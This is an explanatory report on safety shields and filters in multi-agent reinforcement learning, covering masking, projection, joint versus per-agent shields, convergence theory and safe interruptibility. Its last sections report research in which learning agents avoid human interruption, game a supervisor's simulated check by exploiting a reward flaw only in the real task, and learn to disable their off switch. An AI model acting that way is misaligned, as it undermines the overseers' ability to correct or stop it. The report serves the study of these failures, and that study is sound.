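# How Shield Interventions Distort Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

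## What a shield does during training

A shield is a program that sits between a learning agent and its environment. It checks every action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces those that could break a safety rule, such as "never fly into a wall". Engineers want shields because the agent learns by trial and error, and on a real drone or car some errors are too harmful to allow even once. Shielding is fairly well understood for a single agent. It is harder with a team, because changing one agent's action also changes the experience that the other agents learn from.

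### Reinforcement learning, alone and in teams

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and a new state. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state or gives each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Many methods also learn a critic, a function Q(s, a) that estimates the future reward after action a in state s.

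Q-learning works with such estimates directly. In its simplest form it keeps them in a table and corrects one entry after each step. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available to the agent in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate and the old one. Each update credits one action, a, with the reward and the next state. When a shield has replaced the agent's action, it is not obvious whether a should be the action the agent chose or the one the shield substituted.

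An on-policy method needs experience produced by its own current policy, while an off-policy method can also use actions from other sources, such as an older version of the policy or a different controller. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) pairs on-policy Sarsa with off-policy Q-learning. Sarsa's update uses the value of the next action the policy picks, while Q-learning's uses the value of the best next action, even if the policy picks a different one. This matters for shields because when a shield alters an action, the agent takes one that its policy did not choose.

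The standard model for multi-agent reinforcement learning is the Markov game. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj et al., 2021) defines it as a tuple (N, S, {Aⁱ}, P, {Rⁱ}, γ), where N is the set of agents, S is the set of states, Aⁱ is the set of agent i's actions, and γ is the discount factor. At each step, all agents act simultaneously, producing a joint action a = (a¹, …, aⁿ). P gives the probability of each next state, and Rⁱ gives agent i's reward. Both depend on the joint action, so an agent cannot predict its reward or the next state from its own action alone.

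### How a shield tells safe from unsafe

Shields began as monitors that correct a system's outputs while it runs. They came from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at AAAI 2018) brought them to reinforcement learning. Its method constructs a shield from a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment that includes only what matters for safety. The rule is written in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the tank never overflows".

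An algorithm then treats the two as a game. The environment may make any move the model permits, the agent responds, and the agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. To solve the game, the algorithm marks the unsafe states, then repeatedly marks every state from which the environment could force the agent into a marked one, until there are no more to add. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state.

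One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and flows out at up to 1 litre a second. The valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. The agent's actual task is to save heating energy, but the model used to build the shield leaves out heating, which is why a shield can be feasible where a full plan is not.

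A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a shield cannot prevent a danger the model leaves out. The paper also describes a looser kind of shield, which permits an action if the risk of an accident within a set number of steps stays below a threshold. In one demonstration, a simulated drone delivered packages between buildings in gusty wind, under thresholds of 0, 3 and 5 per cent over 20 steps. With the 3 and 5 per cent thresholds, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than it did with no shield or with a threshold of zero, under which it took a long detour around the buildings. This result comes from a single small grid world, but it suggests that a shield's strictness affects learning as well as safety.

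### Masking, replacement and projection

Suppose a drone is 2 metres from a wall and can move towards it at −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 metres per second. The safety rule caps this speed at half the remaining distance per second, so the limit is currently 1 metre per second. The half-trained policy gives the unsafe speed of 2 a probability of 0.6 and each of the other four a probability of 0.1.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the possible interventions into three kinds:

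- Masking removes the speed of 2 from the list before the policy chooses, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.
- Replacement lets the policy choose first. If the choice is unsafe, the shield swaps in a safe action, which need not resemble the original. It might be a fixed manoeuvre such as hovering, or a random pick from the safe actions.
- Projection also acts after the choice, but moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, here a speed of 1.

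The proposed action is the one the policy chooses, and the executed action is the one the drone carries out. An override is a time step at which the two differ.

| Intervention | Share of steps with an override | Executed speeds −2, −1, 0, 1 (probabilities) |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Replacement by hovering | 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 |
| Replacement at random | 0.6 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
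| Projection | 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 |

Masking and random replacement produce the same flights here because the four safe speeds started out equally likely, but the training data differ. The drone carries out every choice recorded under masking and only four in ten of those recorded under random replacement. Projection concentrates experience at the edge of the safe set, so this drone spends most of its time flying as fast as the rule allows.

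Which kind of shield is practical depends on the problem. Masking requires the full set of safe actions before every choice and a learning algorithm that accepts it. Projection requires a meaningful distance between actions, which "open the valve" and "close the valve" do not have. Replacement requires only one known safe action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lets the user choose this fallback, which can be braking, doing nothing, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent's critic rates highest.

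For continuous controls such as motor thrust, the usual shield is a safety filter, which usually projects an unsafe command to the nearest safe one. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the state that must never become negative. The filter keeps h from becoming negative by limiting how fast it may shrink. The drone's speed rule is a simple case, where h is the distance to the wall and the condition is dh/dt ≥ −0.5 h. The drone may approach at 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away, but only at 10 centimetres per second when it is 20 centimetres away, so it never reaches the wall. For many systems, the filter can find the nearest safe command by solving a small optimization problem at every step. Finding a suitable h is harder, and Krasowski and colleagues note that moving obstacles add to the difficulty, which is a problem for teams because each agent's teammates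 are moving obstacles.

### One shield for the team, or several

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended shielding to teams. In one of their small examples, a blue and an orange agent share a corridor of six cells, numbered from left to right, and each can move left, move right or stay. The shield models only the distance between them. If blue is in cell 3 and orange is in cell 4, three of the nine joint actions cause a collision: blue stays while orange moves left, blue moves right while orange stays, or both move towards each other.

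A central shield receives the joint action and replaces it if it is one of those three. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues require the shield to interfere minimally. It may override a joint action only if that action would break the rule, a principle they took from the single-agent work, and it must then change the actions of as few agents as possible. If blue proposes to stay and orange proposes to move left, their shield makes orange stay too and gives it a small penalty. But this requirement does not determine which agent must give way. Moving blue left and letting orange proceed would also change only one action.

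Central shields quickly become hard to compute as agents are added, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially. On their grid maps, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two agents. Their alternative, factored shielding, assigns each shield a part of the space and the agents currently in it. In the corridor, one shield might cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. An agent can cross the border only if both shields allow it, and otherwise stays put. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that because no information passes between the shields, they can block safe moves and leave agents stuck at the borders.

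Both arrangements assume that agents and shields can communicate instantly. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) drops that assumption and gives each agent its own shield, which has no access to the teammates' proposed actions. Each agent then needs a list of permitted actions, and every combination of actions from these lists must be safe. The algorithm starts from one safe joint action and tries adding others one at a time, keeping an action only if it is safe with every combination of actions already on the other agents' lists. It also checks that each shield can track its internal state without observing the teammates' actions.

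In the corridor, if the procedure starts from "both stay", it ends with blue free to stay or move left and orange free to stay or move right. This allows four of the six safe joint actions. One of the two it excludes is "both move right", which is safe only if the agents do it together. If the procedure starts from "both move left" instead, orange may do anything and blue must always back away. Melcer and colleagues describe this as giving one agent the right of way.

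*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that per-agent shields of this kind are stricter than the central shield they come from, because they exclude moves that are safe only when agents coordinate. The loss can be small. In the two-agent grid worlds of Melcer and colleagues, the central shield permitted an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the per-agent shields permitted 22.07. But agents on an open grid are rarely next to each other, and a crowded team would presumably lose more. Melcer and colleagues also report that they wrote several versions of their environment models, each with subtle but serious bugs, before they had accurate ones.

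### How the agents in a team learn

The choice of shield is separate from the choice of learning method. An independent learner keeps values only for its own actions, Qⁱ(s, aⁱ), and treats its teammates as part of the environment. A joint-action learner keeps values for combinations of all agents' actions, Q(s, a¹, …, aⁿ), so it can separate its own contribution from its teammates'. However, it has more values to learn. With five actions per agent, two agents have 25 combinations in each state and four agents have 625.

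Centralized training with decentralized execution is a compromise between the two and, according to Amato, the most common approach. During training, a critic may use information about the whole team. Each agent's policy uses only what that agent can observe, and the critic is not used once training ends.

Four algorithms recur in the experiments on shielded agents:

- Q-learning, in the form above, usually runs as a set of independent learners.
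- MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) is an off-policy method in which each agent's critic takes in the actions of all agents.
- MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimization) is an on-policy method that combines a central critic with a limit on how far each update can shift a policy.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) is an off-policy method that trains a policy and a critic together and rewards the policy for staying somewhat random.

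Alshiekh and colleagues argued that if a shield corrects a single agent's actions by a fixed rule, and the learner can observe the shield's internal state, then the shield and environment together form another environment. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments therefore converges in this one too. The argument does not carry over to a team, where each agent's surroundings already shift as its teammates learn. A central shield adds to the problem. With blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4, whether the shield lets blue move right depends on what orange proposes at the same moment, and orange's behavior changes during training. Shielded training also raises the questions of what teammates experience when the shield overrides one agent, whether the learner should then record the proposed or the executed action, and whether it should be penalized. Another question is what an agent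 that has always had a shield does once the shield is gone, since it may never have had a reason to stop proposing unsafe actions.

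## Theory: how overriding one agent changes what its teammates experience

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes, for safety filters, the idea that a shield and its environment together form a new environment. It then proves that an agent can train behind a filter without losing any of the performance that safe behavior allows. The theorem is for a single agent and extends easily to a team controlled by one learner, but only part of it holds for agents that learn separately.

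### The filtered decision process

A Markov decision process is a Markov game with one agent. It has transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and a reward r(s, a). Oh and colleagues add a filter φ, a function that takes the state and the proposed action a and returns the executed action φ(s, a). In the resulting filtered decision process, each proposal has the transitions and rewards of the action the agent actually carries out:

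P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

The learner needs no information about φ. It proposes a, observes what happens and updates its estimates for a. For example, when the drone is 2 metres from a wall, its filter caps the approach speed at 1 metre per second, so in the filtered process, proposing 2 metres per second has exactly the same consequences as proposing 1.

The theorem requires a perfect filter. Let Ω be the largest set of states in which the agent can remain safe forever. An action counts as safe if every state it could lead to is in Ω. A perfect filter turns every proposal into a safe action, and leaves a proposal alone if it is already safe. Oh and colleagues also assume that every episode starts in Ω, that rewards are bounded, and that the transitions, the rewards and the filter stay the same throughout training. They then prove three results:

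- The agent never leaves Ω during training, whatever the learning algorithm and however bad its early policies.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one, as long as its usual requirements on step sizes and exploration still hold.
- If a policy is within ε of optimal in the filtered process, then running it through the same filter is safe and comes within ε of the best safe policy in the original process.

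The proof of the last result compares the actions available in the two problems. In the original problem, a safe policy can choose any safe action. In the filtered problem, the learner can propose any action, but the filter maps each proposal to a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged. The same set of actions can therefore be executed in both cases, so the best achievable value is the same in every state of Ω.

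The same reasoning applies to a filter that is safe but too strict. The learner chooses from a smaller set of policies, so it can at most find the best one the filter allows. The per-agent shields of Melcer and colleagues have this limitation.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal between pillars and circling at speed inside a walled square. One of their filters simulated each proposed action, followed by a fallback manoeuvre, to check that the car could still stop. With this filter, the car had no safety violations in five training runs per task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of two methods without a filter. A second filter used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered method. Both filters only approximate the perfect one, so the result seems to hold even when the filter is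 somewhat imperfect, at least on simple tasks.

However, the theorem covers only the executed policy. The learner may keep proposing unsafe actions, because in the filtered process they have the same value as the safe actions that replace them. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They prove that when a filter projects several unsafe proposals to one safe action, an accurate critic assigns them all the same value, so it does not push the policy back towards the safe set. This is why the theorem requires the same filter after training as during it.

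### From one agent to a team

For a team, φ maps the state s and the joint proposal a = (a¹, …, aⁿ) to a joint action, of which agent i carries out φⁱ(s, a). The transition probabilities become P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)), and agent i's reward becomes Rⁱ(s, φ(s, a)). The central shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues works this way, and the environment computes every agent's reward from the executed joint action. An agent whose proposal went through unchanged can therefore receive the reward for a joint action the team never proposed.

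Suppose first that a single learner observes the full state, chooses the joint action and maximizes one reward shared by the whole team. The joint action can then be treated as a single action, so the game is an ordinary decision process, and the theorem applies without change if φ is perfect for joint actions. The practical obstacle is the number of joint actions. Without the shared reward, the team would have no single quantity to maximize.

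Now suppose that each agent learns separately. Jiang and Lu (2023), in *Best Possible Q-Learning*, give the transition probabilities that one agent faces, which they obtain by averaging over its teammates' policies. Let a⁻ⁱ be the teammates' proposals and π⁻ⁱ(a⁻ⁱ | s) their probability. Adding the filter to the formula gives

Pⁱ(s′ | s, aⁱ) = Σ π⁻ⁱ(a⁻ⁱ | s) P(s′ | s, φ(s, aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ))

where the sum runs over all combinations a⁻ⁱ. The agent's expected reward is the same kind of average. Without a filter, teammates' proposals affect agent i only through what the teammates do. With a joint filter, they also help determine what agent i itself does.

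The safety result still holds, because the filter blocks every unsafe joint action no matter who proposed it or why. But the convergence result no longer holds, because it requires fixed transition probabilities and Pⁱ changes whenever the teammates update π⁻ⁱ. This problem exists even without a shield, and Jiang and Lu point out that it leaves independent Q-learning with no convergence guarantee. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that independent learners can fail to converge outside a few special settings, although they often do well in practice.

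The optimality result fails even earlier, at the definition of a perfect filter. Such a filter must leave safe actions unchanged, but whether one agent's action is safe may depend on what its teammates propose. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) also deals with sets of safe actions that depend on what the other agents do.

Having the agents learn one at a time would restore part of the guarantee. If agent i's teammates keep their policies fixed, Pⁱ is fixed too, and agent i can learn its best response to them. Amato notes that repeating this for one agent after another leads a cooperative team to a local optimum. This result is weaker than the single-agent theorem because a local optimum can be worse than the best joint policy.

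Another approach is to give each agent a filter φⁱ(s, aⁱ) that ignores the other agents' proposals. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for two-player zero-sum games, using filters that permit only actions that are safe whatever the opponent does. It proves that a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game, where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, is also an equilibrium among safe policies in the original game. The proof again relies on a perfect filter leaving safe actions unchanged. If a player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy, it could propose that policy in the filtered game and gain there too.

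This theorem describes equilibria but does not guarantee that separate learners will reach one. Wu and colleagues trained two policies with separate learners in a game where simulated four-legged robots race to each other's end line. Their robots won 76.5 per cent of games against robots trained with eight other methods. They also broke a safety rule in about 10 per cent of games because their learned filters only approximate perfect ones.

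A filter on one agent also affects its teammates, because overriding the agent's actions changes how it behaves towards them. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shielded only some of the agents in a group and found that this also influenced the unshielded ones, which could make the whole group much safer.

### Two robots at a doorway

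A small example shows how a joint filter changes what each robot learns. Robots A and B meet at a doorway that only one can pass through at a time. Each proposes to go or to wait. Passing through gives a robot a reward of 10, waiting gives it −1, and a collision gives each robot −30. If both propose to go, the shield makes B wait. Each encounter is a single step, so the value of a proposal is its expected reward.

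Let p be the probability that A proposes go. If B proposes go, it passes when A waits and earns 10. When A also proposes go, the shield makes B wait and B earns −1. The value of B's go is therefore

10(1 − p) − p = 10 − 11p

This is 7.8 when p is 0.2 and 0.1 when p is 0.9. The doorway and the shield are the same in both cases, and B's estimate has to fall only because A has learned to go more often.

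The shield never overrides A, and with the shield in place, A's go is worth 10 whatever B does. Without the shield, A's go would be worth 10 − 40q, where q is the probability that B proposes go. The table compares this shield with three alternatives.

| Shield | Value of B's go | At p = 0.2 | At p = 0.9 | Value of A's go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 − 40p | 2 | −26 | 10 − 40q |
| Central, makes B wait if both go | 10 − 11p | 7.8 | 0.1 | 10 |
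| Central, makes A wait if both go | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 − 11q |
| Separate, B must always wait | −1 | −1 | −1 | 10 |

The shield does not make the robots' environments less stable overall. When p rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the value of B's go falls by 28 without a shield. With the original shield, it falls by only 7.7, and the value of A's go does not change. The shield reduces this variation because it removes collisions, which are the largest source of it here. Similarly, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that unsafe actions may destabilize learning, which would help explain why shielded agents learned better policies on some of their maps. They did not test this explanation or include a full theoretical analysis of how shields affect convergence.

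The separate shields in the last row remove the variation entirely, but they never let B pass, even when A waits. Filters like those of Wu and colleagues would be stricter and make both robots wait forever, because going is unsafe for either robot if the other might go too.

The shield also hides the harm of an unsafe proposal from both robots. For B, proposing go is worth 10 − 11p and waiting is worth −1. The two are equal if A always goes. Otherwise B does strictly better by proposing go every time, even if the shield overrides it in nearly every encounter. Without the shield, B should wait once p exceeds 0.275. A has even less reason for caution, since its go always earns 10. Both robots can therefore learn to propose go every time, and would collide at their first encounter without the shield. This calculation assumes that B's learner credits the proposed action and that B receives no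 penalty for being overridden. Later sections change each assumption in turn.

A single learner that controls both robots and maximizes their total reward has the same problem. The robots earn a total of 9 when one passes and the other waits. With the shield, three of the four joint proposals lead to this result, including "both go". All three are optimal in the filtered process, so the theorem does not guarantee that the learner will choose one of the two that are safe without a shield. If it settles on "both go" and someone removes the shield, the total drops to −60.

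Which robot the shield overrides also affects who gets to pass. Without a shield, there are two stable arrangements with fixed roles. Either A goes and B waits, or B goes and A waits. In the second, A has no reason to switch because going would cause a collision. If the shield makes B give way, A can propose go and pass safely, so the second arrangement is no longer stable. Suppose B carried something urgent and its reward for passing was 20. Letting B through first would then earn a total of 19, compared with 9 for letting A through first. A single learner maximizing the total would find the better arrangement, but two robots that each maximize their own reward would tend towards the worse one, because the shield lets A go without risking a collision.

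### Corrections between moving robots

With continuous controls, a filter usually adjusts both robots a little instead of stopping one. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, derive the correction for robots that control their velocity directly. For robots i and j, let h be the gap between them minus a safety margin of 0.2 metres. The filter limits their combined approach speed to αh, where α is a constant. It picks the pair of velocities within this limit that is closest to what the robots proposed.

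Let r_i and r_j be the proposed velocities, and let n be the arrow of length 1 that points from j to i. The product n · r_i is the speed at which i proposes to move away from j, so it is negative if i approaches. Similarly, n · r_j is positive if j approaches i. If the proposals break the limit, and no other constraint affects the result, Proposition 7 of the paper gives i's executed velocity as

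y_i = r_i − ½ (αh + n · r_i − n · r_j) n

The bracketed expression is the allowed approach speed minus the proposed one. When it is negative, the robots are approaching too fast, and the filter removes half of the excess from each robot. This even split minimizes the sum of the squared changes.

The paper sets α to 3 per second, so when h is 0.2 metres, the limit αh is 0.6 metres per second. Suppose each robot proposes to approach the other at 1 metre per second. Their combined speed of 2 metres per second exceeds the limit by 1.4, so the filter slows each robot by 0.7, to 0.3 metres per second.

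Now suppose j proposes to stand still and i still proposes to approach at 1 metre per second. The excess is 0.4, so the filter corrects each robot's velocity by 0.2. Robot i slows to 0.8 metres per second, while j backs away at 0.2, although its proposal was harmless. If i proposed 2 metres per second, j would back away at 0.7. The effect of j's proposal to stand still therefore depends on how aggressively i has learned to fly.

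A shield that changed as few agents' actions as possible, like that of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, would instead slow i to 0.6 metres per second and leave j alone. The projection has a smaller sum of squared corrections, but it overrides two robots rather than one.

The formula also limits how well a robot can learn to predict these corrections. Robot i can observe its distance to j, and it has its own proposal, but it may be unable to tell what j is about to propose. Let o_i be everything i observes. Proposition 7 states that, when the limit is active, the expected squared difference between the filter's output y_i and the action of any policy based on o_i is at least

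¼ Var(n · r_j | o_i)

The variance measures how uncertain j's proposed approach speed remains after i's observation. The filter passes half of any change in j's speed on to i, and squaring that half gives the factor ¼.

If the two cases above are equally likely and look the same to i, the filter would have i approach at 0.3 metres per second in one and at 0.8 in the other. The best single guess is 0.55, which is always wrong by 0.25, so the squared error is 0.0625. The variance of j's speed, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, is 0.25, and a quarter of that is also 0.0625. Only information about j's intentions, for example from communication or an observation that reveals where j is heading, can reduce this error, so more training data or a larger network would not help.

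A robot can still be safe without such information. Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that the limit can be split in advance. If each robot approaches at no more than half of αh, here 0.3 metres per second, their combined speed can never exceed 0.6. Each robot can follow this rule using only its own observations. The safety margin also absorbs small violations. With the paper's values, two robots cannot collide if each exceeds its half by less than 0.3 metres per second at every step, so a guess of 0.55 would still be acceptable. Following the rule strictly reduces speed, since i must slow to 0.3 even when j stands still and the joint filter would have allowed 0.8. Gadipudi and colleagues use a version of this split to train policies that later fly without a filter.

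### Three sources of change

The value of an agent's proposal can change during shielded training for three reasons, each requiring a different remedy.

The first is that teammates learn, which happens with or without a shield and can affect proposals the shield never changes. Suppose the doorway robots share their total reward. The shield never overrides B's proposal to wait, but waiting is useful only if A goes, so the proposal's value is 11p − 2. That value rises from 0.2 to 7.9 as p rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Letting agents learn in turns removes this change within each turn.

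The second is that an override can depend on what teammates propose. With separate rewards, this accounts for the entire fall in the value of B's go from 7.8 to 0.1. A fixed shield does not cause drift by itself. If A keeps p fixed, the value of B's go is also fixed, although B still gets a mix of 10s and −1s for the same proposal. When A's policy changes, the effect of B's own proposal changes too, because the override depends on both proposals. Separate filters prevent this, but they forbid some safe joint actions. A joint-action learner can avoid the mixed rewards by keeping one value for "both go" and another for "A waits, B goes". In the doorway, these stay at −1 and 10 for B however A behaves. In longer tasks they may still drift, because later rewards depend on what the teammates do next.

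The third is that the shield itself changes. Suppose A always proposes go with probability 0.9, and an engineer changes the shield so that it makes A wait instead of B. The value of B's go jumps from 0.1 to 10, although neither robot has changed its policy. The guarantee for a single learner controlling the whole team no longer holds either, because Oh and colleagues assume a fixed filter. The shield also changes whenever the team learns it together with the task. The 2024 paper on generalized Nash equilibrium, for example, alternates between improving a joint safety policy, which determines the safe actions, and improving the task policy. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by training their filters first and keeping them fixed while the robots learn to play.

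## Theory: which learning rules are unaffected by interruptions

Before the work on filtered decision processes, researchers studied learning robots that a person sometimes takes control of. They wanted the robot to learn what it would have learned without any interference. A shield also takes control away from the learner, and some parts of their theory apply to shields, but the most useful remedy for teams does not.

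### Interrupting a single learner

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn more by fetching boxes from outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it in, so the trip earns nothing. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, even though its designers gave it the right rewards for the task.

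Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy rather than as an event in its environment. In a Markov decision process, an interruption scheme has three parts. I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption, π_INT is the policy that then takes over, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how often the takeover succeeds. If π is the agent's own policy, it takes action a with probability

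θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

An agent is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π_INT, some schedule raises θ to 1 while π still becomes optimal for a world without interruptions. The limit θ is needed because an agent that always lost control in some state could never try other actions there and so could not learn their value.

Q-learning meets this definition. Its update doesn't depend on whether a person forced the current action, and it uses the value of the best next action even if a person will force a different one. Interruptions change only how often each action gets an update, so the usual convergence proof works if the agent keeps trying every action. For example, if the agent explores with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state and θ is 1 − 1/√n, the chance of exploring without interruption is at least 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit,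 which guarantees that the agent tries every action infinitely often.

Standard Sarsa does not meet the definition, because its update uses the next action the agent actually takes, even if a person forced it. Orseau and Armstrong show this with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9, or earn 1 and move to the second state. There it can earn 1 again, but an interruption would force an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, always choosing the reward of 1 is worth 2, and always staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, trying to earn 1 every time is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing the next action in the update from the agent's own policy, whatever the agent does. They leave open whether methods that search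 directly over policies can be fixed as easily.

### Interruptions in a team

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extends the problem to multiple agents. In its example, Adam's self-driving car is ahead of Bob's on a narrow road. Adam often brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to do so when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car can learn to tailgate, despite a small penalty, because Adam then never brakes. It learns this from interruptions to another car, so making each car safely interruptible on its own would not solve the problem.

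The single-agent definition is also hard to apply here. It refers to an optimal policy, but the best policy for one agent depends on its teammates, and the team may never converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead look at one update at a time. A team has dynamic safe interruptibility if two conditions hold for all interruption schemes of the kind above:

- There is a schedule under which θ rises to 1 while the agents still try every joint action in every state infinitely often.
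- Given the agents' current Q-values, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new Q-value does not depend on θ.

This is weaker than the single-agent definition. Interruptions can still affect which states the team visits most, and may steer the team towards one equilibrium if the game has several.

The exploration condition can also take a very long time to satisfy. One schedule that works sets the exploration probability to 1/log t at step t and θ to 1 − 1/log t. If someone tries to interrupt every agent at every step, the chance that all m agents explore freely at the same time is 1/(log t)²ᵐ. At the millionth step, this is about 1 in 190 for one agent, 1 in 36,000 for two and 1 in 1.3 billion for four. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that this is a worst case and that faster schedules may be enough in practice.

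For joint-action learners, they prove that Q-learning satisfies both conditions, provided every agent can observe the others' actions. To prove the second condition, they fix a state and an executed joint action. The environment determines the rewards and the next state from these alone, whether or not a person forced any of the actions. The Q-learning formula does not contain θ either, so the new Q-value does not depend on θ. They call learning rules with this property neutral. Standard Sarsa is not neutral, because its data include a next action that someone may have forced.

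Neutral rules are not enough for independent learners. The counterexample is a game with one state, in which agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 and both earn 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force A to choose 0 and B to choose 1, each with probability θ. Suppose B currently prefers 1 and explores with probability ε, picking at random between the two actions. When A chooses 0, it earns the reward only if B also chooses 0, which has probability

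(ε/2)(1 − θ)

With ε = 0.2, this probability is 0.1 if θ is 0 and 0.01 if θ is 0.9. It falls further if B prefers 0, from 0.9 to 0.09. A's update depends on θ because A keeps a single value for choosing 0 and cannot tell a free choice by B from a forced one.

### Discarding the interrupted steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues restore the guarantee by giving every agent a signal after each step that shows whether anyone was under interruption. If so, all agents discard the step. To see why this works, take agent i, which executes aⁱ in state s, and let a⁻ⁱ be its teammates' actions. In the remaining data, the probability of a next state s′ and reward r is

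Σ P(a⁻ⁱ | s, aⁱ, no interruption) P(s′, r | s, aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ)

where the sum runs over all combinations a⁻ⁱ. The second factor describes the environment, which interruptions do not change. The first factor describes the teammates on steps without an interruption. Interruptions depend on the state and on chance, but not on what anyone is about to choose, so on these steps the teammates simply follow their own policies. The sum is therefore the same as it would be if θ were always 0. The agents still have to cope with each other's learning, but the interruptions no longer add to the problem.

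The proof fails if interruptions depend on how an action turns out. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, gives an example with two actions, *a* and *b*. Action *b* is better, because it is worth γ/2 and *a* is worth γ/3. But *a* sometimes leads to a bad state. Suppose a person interrupts the agent whenever it reaches that state and deletes the whole episode. The remaining episodes contain only the good outcomes of *a*, so the estimated value of *a* rises to 2γ/3. The agent now prefers *a*, which leads to more interruptions.

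### Algorithms that ignore modified actions and algorithms that adapt

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study a broader class of interventions on a single agent. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. This function can depend on the whole policy, so it covers action constraints, human overseers and even damaged motors. They compare four algorithms:

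- Q-learning learns the policy that would be optimal without any modification.
- Virtual Sarsa, which draws the next action in its update from the unmodified policy, learns the same thing.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually executes. It takes account of modifications at later steps but chooses its current action as if nothing would modify it. In some environments it has no stable solution.
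- Evolution strategies try out variations of a whole policy and favor those that earn the most, so they adapt fully to the modification.

The modification affects neither Virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy, nor Q-learning, which is off-policy. Whether it affects an algorithm depends on which next action, if any, the algorithm uses in its update.

In their main experiment, an agent chooses between a real task and a simulated copy, and ends up in the other one 10 per cent of the time. It can complete either task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 2 in the real task and 0 in the simulation, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each. Before the real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which reduces its reward by 3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all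 100 training runs.

They also used modified versions of two grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017). In one, the agent can press a button that disables its off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random. The table gives the results, with expected rewards calculated from the rules of the oversight task.

| Algorithm | Policy in the oversight task | Expected reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
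|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Chooses the real task, exploits in both | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation, exploits in both | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Chooses the real task, exploits only there | 2.7 | Yes | No |

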